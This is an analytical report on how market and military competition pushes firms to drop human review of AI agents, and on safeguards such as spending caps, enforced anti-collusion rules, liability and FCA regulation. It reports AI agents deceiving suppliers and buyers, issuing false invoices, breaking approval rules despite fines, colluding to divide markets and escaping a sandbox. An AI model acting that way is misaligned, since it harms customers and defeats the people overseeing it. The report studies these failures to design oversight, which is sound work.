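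The testing requirement addresses accidents better than inadvertent escalation. Testers can check on a range whether a weapon recognises a tank, but not whether a foreign government will treat the destruction of that tank as an act of war.

Companies can set stricter limits than the directive. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons because it considered today's AI too unreliable to control them. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons as such, so the company's terms would have ruled out a use that the government's rules allow.

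Governments have gone furthest toward ensuring human control in the case of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made a commitment of this kind, and Israel and North Korea have not. These commitments are political statements with no way to verify them. They also cover only the decision, not the warnings, forecasts and options that lead up to it, where language models are most likely to have an influence.

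No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and restrict all others.

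Support for the talks is broad but does not include every major military power. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among the opponents. In November 2025, a General Assembly committee passed a follow-up resolution by 156 to 5, with the United States joining Russia in voting against it. The Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority, but they are not binding. The Geneva group works by consensus, so any one state developing these weapons can block the text.

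## Why competition weakens human review

A government may be willing to limit its use of autonomous weapons, but refuse if it expects its enemies to ignore the limits. Companies face a similar choice about *human review*, in which a person must approve an AI system's action before it takes effect. Each company may prefer that all of them keep human review, but drop its own because it fears losing business to a faster rival.

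### The review dilemma

Suppose Ann and Ben own competing wholesale firms that use AI agents to negotiate sales. Each can have an employee check every deal or let the agent close deals alone. The table shows invented weekly profits, in thousands of dollars.

| | Ben keeps review | Ben drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps review** | Ann 10, Ben 10 | Ann 6, Ben 12 |
| **Ann drops review** | Ann 12, Ben 6 | Ann 8, Ben 8 |

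If Ben keeps review, Ann earns 12 by dropping hers and 10 by keeping it. If Ben drops his, she earns 8 by dropping hers and 6 by keeping it. Ann earns more by dropping review whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him, so both drop it and earn 8 each, when they would have earned 10 each by keeping it. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Each firm earns 10 if both keep human review. A firm that drops review saves 3 in wages and delay, and takes 2 in business from a rival that is still waiting for approvals. But its agent then makes mistakes that an employee would have caught, such as promising goods the firm doesn't have. Those mistakes cost the firm 3 and its rival 2, because disappointed customers stop trusting wholesalers in general. If only one firm drops review, it earns 10 + 3 + 2 − 3 = 12, and its rival earns 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. If both drop it, neither takes business from the other,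 and each earns 10 + 3 − 3 − 2 = 8.

The argument therefore needs four premises: review takes time or money, rivals gain from the delay, part of the harm falls on others, and the firms can't make a binding agreement. If review were free, Ann would earn only 9 by dropping it on her own. If customers never switched to the faster firm, she would earn 10 whether or not she dropped review.

A law could also change the result. If whoever drops review had to pay customers 3 in compensation, Ann would earn 9 by dropping review and 10 by keeping it while Ben keeps his. If Ben has dropped his, she would earn 5 by dropping hers and 6 by keeping it. Any payment above 2 is enough to make keeping review more profitable, but only if Ann expects to pay it. If customers win half of their cases, a payment of 3 costs her 1.5 on average, and she again earns more by dropping review.

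Liability also has to fall on someone who will change their behavior in response. *Business Arena* (2026) tests language models as sellers and fines them when they trade without required approvals. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no such violations. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 and $39,650. Both kept breaking the rules despite paying about $2,280 per violation, though a human owner facing those bills would probably replace the agent. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* reports more encouraging results from another simulation. Its selling agents exploited weaknesses in a reputation system without being told to, but they deceived buyers less when the market enforced warrants, which are guarantees behind sellers' claims.

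### What review costs and when rivals gain

Human review delays work most when an agent could otherwise run without stopping. Goldman reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) that agents meant to work overnight still need someone to oversee them. An agent that needs approval at 11 p.m. and gets it at 7 a.m. loses eight hours, while a firm whose manager approves new prices every Monday loses almost no time.

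The delay from human review helps a rival only if customers won't wait. Human buyers often will, but AI buyers may not. The AI buyers in the Magentic Marketplace experiments usually took the first offer, so a seller that paused for approval would often have lost the sale to a rival with a worse offer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will become agent-only where agents outcompete people on speed or cost. That prediction is plausible for markets where deals close before a person could read the offer.

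Competition has not yet removed human review from British finance, where very few firms give agents broad autonomy. The savings from removing it may still be small, or firms may fear their regulators. In AI development more widely, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes a trend towards letting agents decide more without human input.

There is also little evidence that more scrupulous agents earn less. Claude Opus 4.8 did earn less, but that may have been because it was easy to fool.

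### Keeping review without a contract

Ann and Ben might keep review without a binding agreement, for the same reason that two petrol stations might keep their prices high. If Ann drops review, she earns 12 this week instead of 10. If Ben then drops his for good, she earns 8 every week after that. With a discount factor of δ, keeping review is worth 10/(1 − δ) to her and dropping it is worth 12 + 8δ/(1 − δ), so she keeps it if δ ≥ 1/2.

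However, Ben has to notice when Ann stops reviewing deals. A price cut is public, but nobody outside Ann's office can see whether an employee read a deal before approving it. If Ben has probability ρ of finding out, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ). A one-in-ten chance gives a threshold of about 0.91, which a patient firm easily meets, but the threshold approaches 1 as ρ approaches zero.

Even without a binding agreement, firms may therefore be able to keep human review if they compete with each other every week and can see some of each other's methods. This is much harder in war, where the side that drops review might win before the other can respond.

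### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

Competition can also make an agent's mistakes more harmful to other people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) argue that the public usually suffers the harm from deceptive marketing and disinformation, while the organisations responsible may pay only if a court finds them liable. They tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it more deceptive.

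El and Zou had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote two versions of every message, and a simulated audience of 20 people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to be truthful and later used GPT-4o to check the messages for false claims.

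The table shows the results for text feedback on subjects that the models had not seen in training.

| Contest | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% of messages | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
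| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. One post about a bombing reported 80 deaths, while the news article reported at least 78. El and Zou also found that both models produced more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts.

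The paper's abstract makes the trade-off between sales and deception look more consistent than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models. With the simpler training method, Qwen's false sales claims rose by more than half while its win rate hardly changed.

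Deception also can't explain most of Llama's success in sales. Only 2.6% of its trained pitches contained false claims. Even if all of those had won instead of half, they would have added 1.3 points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9. The remaining improvement must have come from better honest pitches or from exaggeration that GPT-4o did not count as false. The improvement carried over to human readers, who preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. A seller could therefore discard the false pitches and keep most of the extra sales.

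A seller may not notice any change. An employee who read 100 of Llama's pitches would expect to find two or three false ones whether or not the model had been trained, and the seller could tell from the sales figures only that the training had worked. These models are small by 2026 standards, and both of El and Zou's training methods relied on the audience's choices. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of the increase came from competing for an audience.

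### Agents under pressure to meet a target

A firm that is losing to faster rivals may also demand more from its agents, and a badly chosen target can encourage misconduct. *CoffeeBench* (2026) describes a simulated coffee trade with two competing roasters. When the agents simply maximised profit, none traded with its rival or sent it a message.

The researchers then gave the roasters a target of either $20,000 in revenue or $8,000 in profit, more than any model had reached before, and warned them that they would be replaced if they missed it. They also told the roasters with the revenue target that no other measure mattered and that the method was entirely up to them. A revenue target is easy to abuse because two roasters can sell each other the same beans and both report more revenue without earning anything. An owner who doesn't review the deals might mistake the extra revenue for real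 growth.

Poor results alone may not make agents less honest. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), the odds of sending deceptive or otherwise misaligned messages were 0.85 times as high for agents whose revenue had been falling for three days as for other agents. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.28 to 2.45, so falling revenue could have cut the odds by almost three-quarters or more than doubled them.

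Some agents misbehave when told only to make money. In a working paper described by Harvard (2026), Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to test 20 commercial models on running a simulated business. They found a broad pattern of misconduct, although the instructions neither called for nor prohibited it. *CoffeeBench* found none under similar instructions, perhaps because its agents had fewer profitable ways to cheat. A firm that drops review therefore can't assume its agent will behave well just because nobody has pressured it.

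### Whether careful adopters can come out ahead

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, argues that caution need not mean losing. Jackson expects regular accidents because people are adding unpredictable AI agents to already complex, tightly connected systems. Success over time therefore depends on the *net benefit* of AI, which is its benefits minus the damage from accidents. A firm or country that adopts AI later but suffers less damage could overtake one that started first.

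Jackson illustrates this with a late starter whose accident costs are 5% lower than the leader's. The outcome depends on the size of those costs. Suppose two firms each gain 100 a year from AI before accident costs, and the careful firm starts two years late. If accidents cost the leader *c* a year, its net gain after *t* years is (100 − *c*)*t*, while the careful firm's is (100 − 0.95*c*)(*t* − 2).

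| Leader's yearly accident costs | Leader's net benefit a year | Careful firm's net benefit a year | When the careful firm catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 362 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 42 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After 6.4 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |

The careful firm catches up within a few years only if accidents destroy most of the benefits. Jackson acknowledges that accidents so far have been fairly cheap, which puts most firms nearer the top of the table than the bottom. The calculation also assumes that accident costs stay constant, that the late starter gets the same benefits from AI, and that the leader hasn't already taken its customers. But Jackson also notes that late starters can learn from the leader's mistakes and don't have to repay the cost of developing the technology.

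Human review is harder to justify in this way, because a late start happens once while review costs something every year. In the third row, being careful saves 4.5 a year, so the careful firm never catches up if review costs more than that in wages and delay. Jackson's case is about resilience in general, including containing and recovering from accidents, and some of those measures may slow a firm down much less than having a human approve every action.

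The argument also depends on who bears the losses from accidents. If they fall mostly on customers or bystanders, a careless leader stays ahead. Jackson expects firms to be held liable for serious damage, and countries to face diplomatic or economic trouble for it. A liability law would therefore make careful firms more likely to win, as it does for Ann and Ben.

### When approval is no longer review

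Ann can also keep review in name only. Suppose she has one employee review 4,000 deals in an eight-hour day, which leaves 7.2 seconds for each. If one deal in 1,000 is harmful, an employee who approves every deal without reading it makes the right decision 99.9% of the time. Ann can't tell from the approvals whether the employee is paying attention, since a careful reviewer would also approve almost everything.

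Approving deals counts as review only if harmful deals are less likely to be approved than harmless ones. Suppose each of the four harmful deals a day costs Ann $500. A reviewer who catches three saves her $1,500 a day, while one who catches 10% saves her $200 on average, which may not cover the reviewer's wages. Hurrying the reviewer therefore makes it look sensible to drop review altogether.

People also tend to miss things they rarely see. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the target objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. An employee who almost never sees a harmful business deal may also be more likely to miss one, though judging a deal is different from searching an image.

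Reviewers need the right information as well as enough time. When Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it had been paying less than it really had, the email looked like an ordinary request for a discount. An employee would have had to check the purchase records to notice the false claim. Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on some of the names that the Lavender system had marked, which is hardly enough time to examine the evidence independently. People cannot approve each action when a system acts as fast as Knight Capital's faulty program, which made about 1,500 trades a second.

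Nominal review also undermines both forces that could keep Ann from dropping real review. Ben sees that she still employs a reviewer, so he has no reason to retaliate. A law that requires only a person's approval of the deal would not make her liable. She gets most of the benefit of dropping review, and the employee may take the blame for a deal that nobody had time to check. Rules that require "appropriate" human judgment, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, allow the same problem unless someone specifies what the reviewer must be able to find out and how long that takes.

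Ann could instead have her employee review only the 40 largest deals, spending 12 minutes on each. The employee could review those deals properly but would miss any harm in the other 3,960. Opus 5.5's false claim about the price of soda saved it 35 cents a can, so selecting deals by size could easily have missed that claim.

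## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

Most safeguards that researchers and regulators propose for AI agents try to give real contests a feature that games already have. Go servers, for example, reject illegal moves before they reach the board. Software can similarly check every deal against a fixed rule, even at 4,000 deals a day, which is too many for a person to read carefully.

| Feature of games | Safeguard that tries to restore it |
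|---|---|
| Only legal moves are possible | Spending caps and lists of permitted actions |
| Losing costs little | Limits on losses, and small trials |
| Weaknesses come to light in harmless play | Tests against opponents trained to beat the system |
| The same rules bind both sides | Sanctions, and agents that can commit to rules |
| Nobody outside the game gets hurt | Someone who answers for any harm |

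### Limits on what a system may do

A limit is most reliable when a separate program enforces it. Suppose Ann's purchasing agent has to send every order through a payment program, which refuses any order that is above $500, would bring the day's total above $5,000, or goes to a supplier who isn't on a list. A supplier who tricks the agent can then take at most $5,000 a day. If Ann only writes these limits into the agent's instructions, she has to trust the agent to follow them. Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that some buyer agents overspent even though their instructions included a budget.

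A spending cap would not have stopped Qwen 3.8 from sending strangers invoices for work it had not done, because the agent was asking for money rather than spending it. A list of permitted actions that left out invoicing would have stopped it. Either limit fails if the agent can get around the program that enforces it, as OpenAI's agents got around their sandbox in July 2026. Losses can also add up across agents even if each one stays within its cap. If Ann runs 40 agents on the same model and one trick works on all of them, she can lose $200,000 in a day.

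Britain's FCA considers such limits necessary to protect consumers when agents handle their money, O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*. GoCardless, a payments company with an interest in the market, writes in *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) that current payment rules assume a person approves each transaction. It describes one level of autonomy at which an agent prepares a payment and the customer approves it. At the next level, the agent makes recurring payments within agreed limits and the customer checks the results afterwards, so the limits have to prevent the errors the customer would have caught before approving.

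### Limits on losses

Game-playing systems can lose millions of games in training with almost no harm, and a small trial gives a firm a little of the same freedom to make mistakes. Suppose Ann lets her agent close 300 deals with at most $100 at stake in each, so she can lose no more than $30,000. If none goes badly wrong, she can raise the stakes. She can be fairly confident by then that the failure rate is below 1%, because an agent that failed in 1% of deals would get through 300 without a failure only about 5% of the time.

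But this reasoning assumes that later deals will resemble the ones in the trial. A supplier who has found a flaw in the agent has good reason to behave honestly until the stakes are higher.

Loss limits also protect the firm that sets them more than anyone else. A cap on Ann's losses doesn't protect a customer whose order her agent gets wrong, and when many funds limit their losses by selling, they can cause a crash. In war, a commander can limit the forces at risk in one engagement but not the enemy's response.

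The FCA expects firms to keep fallback options and to know how much they depend on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The regulator also recommends that firms consider cyber insurance, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). Insurance spreads the cost of an accident, but it makes accidents rarer only if insurers demand precautions or charge careless firms more.

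### Tests against opponents trained to beat the system

A company or regulator could refuse to deploy a system until testers had tried to train an opponent that beats it. The test would have to specify how much computing power and access to the system the testers get. Testers would also have to train new opponents after every fix, because Go programs trained against known attackers beat those attackers but then lost to new ones.

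No defended Go program would pass a test that required it never to lose to such an attacker. A more practical standard would compare the cost of an attack with what it could earn. Suppose testers spend $100,000 finding a trick that takes $1,000 from Ann's agent each time it is used. A rival would need to use it more than 100 times to make a profit. If Ann's system shuts down after losing $20,000, the attack isn't worth developing.

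But $100,000 is only what these testers spent. A rival might find a cheaper attack, or copy a published one for almost nothing. The comparison also fails when the attacker isn't after money, as in war.

The FCA's October 2026 guidance asks for less than this. It says firms should stress-test their AI systems and criticises those that released automated services without enough testing, but Mondaq notes that it creates no new regulatory expectations. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does require tests against an enemy who adapts, although it does not specify how hard the testers must try.

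### A written ban compared with enforced rules

None of these measures stops two well-tested agents from keeping prices high together. *Institutional AI* tests whether rules can prevent this. It repeats the earlier experiment in which firms run by language models specialised in different products. Two firms each decide how much of two products to make, and prices fall as total output rises. If each firm largely abandons a different product, each gains a near-monopoly on the one it still makes.

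The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the firms tried to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring them.

In the third, a simple program checked the public market figures every round. It looked for firms that changed output in step, output levels that stayed suspiciously similar, products that one firm dominated, and firms that concentrated on one product. A firm it flagged first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Persistent offenders had to stop producing for several rounds. Firms could see each other's status and could recover good standing by spreading their production again. The program never changed a firm's decisions directly.

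Each condition had 90 runs, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash playing against themselves and one another. The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had divided the market compared with competitive equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion (score of 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion (3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
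| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Severe cases fell from 45 to 40 under the written ban, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With GPT-5 Mini, collusion was worse under the ban, with an average score of 3.60 compared with 2.93 without it. Enforced rules cut severe cases to five and lowered the average score for every model and every pair of models.

The paper explains the result with a condition for deterrence, *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the chance of punishment, *S* is its expected cost and Δπ is the extra profit from a round of collusion. If collusion earns a firm an extra $300 a round and the chance of punishment is 25%, the punishment has to cost at least $1,200. But *p* covers a whole monitoring period, so the punishment has to deter collusion over all of its rounds. If the period lasts ten rounds, colluding throughout earns an extra $3,000, and the punishment has to cost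 at least $12,000.

The experiment is good evidence that a written ban is a weak safeguard, but it may overstate the benefit of enforcement. The program checked for two of the signs that determined the score, and it sent firms notices to make a wider range of products. A firm could do that and still keep output low and prices high. Total profits fell by 16%, but fines account for part of that, so the fall doesn't show how much customers gained. Firms under the enforced rules also received regular feedback and advice, unlike firms under the written ban, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

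The threat of punishment alone was not enough either. The program issued 427 fines, and firms in 81 of the 90 runs received at least one warning or penalty.

### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, measured the effect of such interventions on prices. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents competed for 300 rounds in the market that Fish and colleagues had used, with the same two sets of instructions. Garra tried three interventions:

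- a warning in the instructions that a regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices
- a deduction from an agent's profits for sustained overcharging, modelled on the damages a cartel might have to pay
- a third seller that chose a random price close to $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, in every round.

The table shows the results for the instructions that led to higher prices. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

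| Intervention | Average price | Competitive price | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.47 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.47 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages | $1.51 | $1.47 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | $1.33 | $1.39 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

Prices were already below the competitive level with the other instructions, which mention undercutting. The warning and the damages left them slightly higher, though this may be chance. Garra calls the results exploratory because they come from one model and seven runs per combination.

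The agents did not know how the damages worked and saw only their reduced profits. In each round, an agent received π − φ*X*, where π is its ordinary profit, φ is the chance of detection and *X* is its accumulated overcharging. The chance of detection rose when prices had been high for 25 rounds or had just gone up. The new value of *X* was 90% of its previous value plus 15% of the new overcharge, which is the amount by which the agent's price exceeded the competitive price, multiplied by units sold.

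These settings make monopoly pricing unprofitable but leave milder collusion profitable. The next table applies Garra's formulas to two sellers who hold the same price for a long time.

| Price both sellers charge | Profit per round before damages | Damages | Profit after damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competitive) | $22.29 | $0 | $22.29 |
| $1.65 | $28.93 | $2.05 | $26.88 |
| $1.925 (monopoly) | $33.75 | $16.33 | $17.42 |

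Two sellers who steadily charged $1.65 would each earn 21% more than they would by competing, even after paying damages. The DeepSeek agents did not settle at this price on average, but agents better at maximising profit might. Higher damages would remove this advantage. However, the formula requires the regulator to know the competitive price, which it could only estimate in a real market.

The third seller lowered prices the most, even though it didn't try to undercut the others. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, three patient agents charged more than two did. This is probably because their third seller was another profit-maximising agent that could join in the collusion, while Garra's never followed the others' price increases. A regulator therefore can't count on new competitors to lower prices if they use similar agents. Garra also points out that adding a seller to a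 market is a much bigger step than monitoring one.

Both experiments found that penalties reduced collusion more than words did, although two models in *Business Arena* kept breaking the rules despite heavy fines.

Better monitoring would raise *p*, the chance of punishment in the deterrence condition. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) already has a tool that scans public tenders for signs of bid-rigging, and the FCA is developing an agent to help supervise about 9,000 small firms that report market transactions, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). Such tools would not deter tacit collusion where it is legal, because the penalty *S* is then zero.

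### Agents that read each other's programs

Rivals may be able to enforce a rule between themselves without a regulator. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts.

This solves Ann and Ben's dilemma over human review, at least in theory. Suppose both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep review. Otherwise, drop it." Both firms then keep review and earn 10 each, instead of the 8 they each earn when both drop it. If Ben submits anything else, Ann's program drops review and he earns at most 8. Neither can gain by switching programs, so this is an equilibrium.

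The match has to be exact, so one extra space in Ben's program would end the cooperation. Later researchers designed more flexible programs, which cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate, or if it does so when they simulate it.

Real agents are harder to read because a large neural network contains billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them what it will do. Ben could also show Ann one program and run another. If he gave her a full copy of his agent, she could train an attacker against it, as researchers did with KataGo. The firms might do better to share only the small program that decides which deals need approval, and let an auditor confirm that both are using it.

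Program equilibrium can also harm third parties. Ann and Ben's petrol stations could each submit a program that charges the high price if the two programs are identical and sells at cost otherwise. They would share $1,000 a day at their customers' expense, without the repeated punishments that tacit collusion usually requires. A regulator that encouraged agents to make credible commitments would have to forbid this kind.

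### Agreements that make conflict less costly

Rivals who disagree about the outcome of a conflict may still be able to agree to make it less damaging. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed how in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one side better off and neither side worse off. It is *safe* if this is true however the agents would have played the original game.

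In their demand game, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to an expert representative. A representative can demand the desert or yield it, and can raise an army or not. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the country choosing the row.

| | Demand with army | Yield with army | Demand without army | Yield without army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand with army** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
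| **Yield with army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand without army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield without army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An unarmed country cannot defend itself against an armed one. Whatever the other side does, yielding with an army is better than either unarmed option, so both representatives raise armies. If both then demand the desert, they go to war and each country loses 5.

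The two governments can avoid this by publicly giving their representatives the same instruction: "If the other side has this instruction too, raise no army, but choose between demanding and yielding as if you had one and a clash would give us −5. Otherwise, play the original game." The representatives face the same choice as before, so they should make the same decisions. The countries still get 2 and 0 if one demands and the other yields, and 1 each if both yield. But if both demand, they now get 1 each instead of −5.

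When the representatives choose at random in equilibrium, each demands the desert one time in six. War then breaks out once in 36 games, and each country's average payoff is 5/6. With the new instruction, nobody fights and the average payoff rises to 1.

The representatives have to act as if a clash were still costly. If they responded to the real unarmed payoffs, both would always demand the desert and each get 1. A country that expected 2 from the original game would be worse off and might refuse the agreement.

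Companies could use the same idea by sending disputes to cheap arbitration while telling their agents to bargain as if a failed negotiation meant an expensive lawsuit. The guarantee depends on several assumptions, though, which real rivals may not meet:

- **Each side can check the other's instructions and rely on them.** A country that disarms while its rival secretly raises an army gets −5.
- **Representatives play equivalent games in the same way.** Language models may not, since in Touchent's tests even the language Claude reasoned in changed its recommendations.
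- **Representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does.** An agent that sometimes chose to stay unarmed in the original game would break the link between the two games.
- **Neither side changes its representative because of the agreement.** Against an opponent who demands one time in six, always demanding earns an average of 5/6 in the original game and 11/6 under the agreement. Each government would therefore be tempted to send someone more aggressive.

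The last assumption is a particular problem for AI agents, because a company can replace or retrain one in secret. An agreement might have to name the model version each side will use.

### Identity, records and someone who answers for harm

A rule that makes companies pay for harm works only if the victim can find out which company to sue. The CMA, the FCA and two other British regulators said in a joint statement on 30 October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. Legal 500 reports that, under the CMA's guidance, the same applies when another company supplied the agent.

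The FCA's Mills Review proposed identifying both the person and the agent, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A digital identity would show who had authorized the agent, and an agent ID would show which agent was acting and what it could do. For example, Ann could issue her agent a digital certificate that allows it to spend up to $500 an order until Friday. The agent would sign each one with a secret key, and a supplier's software would check the signature and the limits before accepting the order.

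Identity systems only help if different companies accept them. The review noted that the UK does not define agent identity and the separate standards now appearing may not work together. In July 2026 the Treasury promised to consult on a framework for payments by agents, which would cover identity and legal liability. Until then, each firm has to decide how to recognise an agent and establish what its user has authorised, as the FCA told firms in November (summarised in The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*).

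An *activity record* shows what an agent did. In a tamper-evident record, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate every later code. Someone outside the company who holds a copy of the latest code can then detect the change. Signed records could also expose lies between agents. For example, the supplier that Opus 5.5 misled about the price of soda could have asked for a quote signed by the competitor.

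There is little direct evidence that identity systems and records reduce harm, and they can't reveal everything. If two pricing agents colluded tacitly, a perfect record would show only that each had looked at public prices and chosen its own. A register of agents would not have exposed the poker bots, because they passed for people.

*Disclosure* might help people whose agents bargain badly, since Project Deal's participants seemed not to notice when theirs did. According to Legal 500's summary, the CMA's guidance requires businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this could affect their decisions, but doesn't cover how well the AI bargains. A model's name would mean little to most people. A warning that an agent's users typically pay 12% more would be more useful, because they could then switch to a better one. The other side shouldn't see this warning, since a seller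 who knew that a buyer's agent was weak could hold out for a higher price.

### The FCA's plans for incident reporting

On 19 October 2026 the FCA said it would work with industry, other regulators and leading AI developers on a framework for agents in finance. The framework will cover agent identity, the authority that users delegate, accountability, and how agents carry out transactions. The FCA also said that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, which it called a regulatory priority.

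Reports from many firms can reveal a problem that no single firm would notice. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 deals, and 50 firms each use it for 10,000 deals a year. A typical firm sees one mistake and may dismiss it as a fluke, but a regulator that receives about 50 similar reports can warn everyone. Reports of near-misses are especially valuable because they arrive before anyone suffers a loss.

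However, firms can report only what they recognise as a failure. A pricing agent that keeps prices high makes money for its owner, and a fund that sells in a crash is following its rules. Neither firm has an obvious incident to report, so regulators would still need to watch the whole market for these problems. The Mills Review also recommended a coordinated response to AI incidents that affect the whole financial system, according to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*.

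### Safeguards that depend on rivals

A firm can adopt some of these safeguards whatever its competitors do, while others need a regulator or the rival itself.

| Safeguard | Can one firm adopt it alone? | Can one state adopt it alone in a military contest? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions and caps | Yes | Yes, at some cost in speed |
| Limits on losses | Yes, but many similar limits can worsen a crash | Only for its own forces |
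| Tests against trained opponents | Yes | Yes, but it has to guess the enemy's methods |
| Fines and damages | No, it takes a regulator or court | No, neither side can fine the other |
| Matching programs or instructions | No, the rival has to take part | No, and each side would need to inspect the other |
| Agent identity | Only in part, since others have to recognise it | Only in part, since the enemy may not trust it |
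| Activity records | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Only in part, since it also needs other firms' reports | Only in part, since secrecy limits what it can share |

Firms have a commercial reason to adopt caps, loss limits and adversarial tests, because an agent that overspends or falls for tricks costs its owner money. They have no such reason to prevent collusion, which raises their profits. Voluntary safeguards are therefore likely to protect a firm's own money better than its customers'.

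States have fewer options, but a state can still take some steps without its rival's consent. It can keep automated weapons away from a disputed border, require a person's approval before an attack spreads to a new area, and record why its systems fired. If two automated forces clashed by mistake, leaders could use that record to explain what happened over a hotline, though the other side might not believe them.
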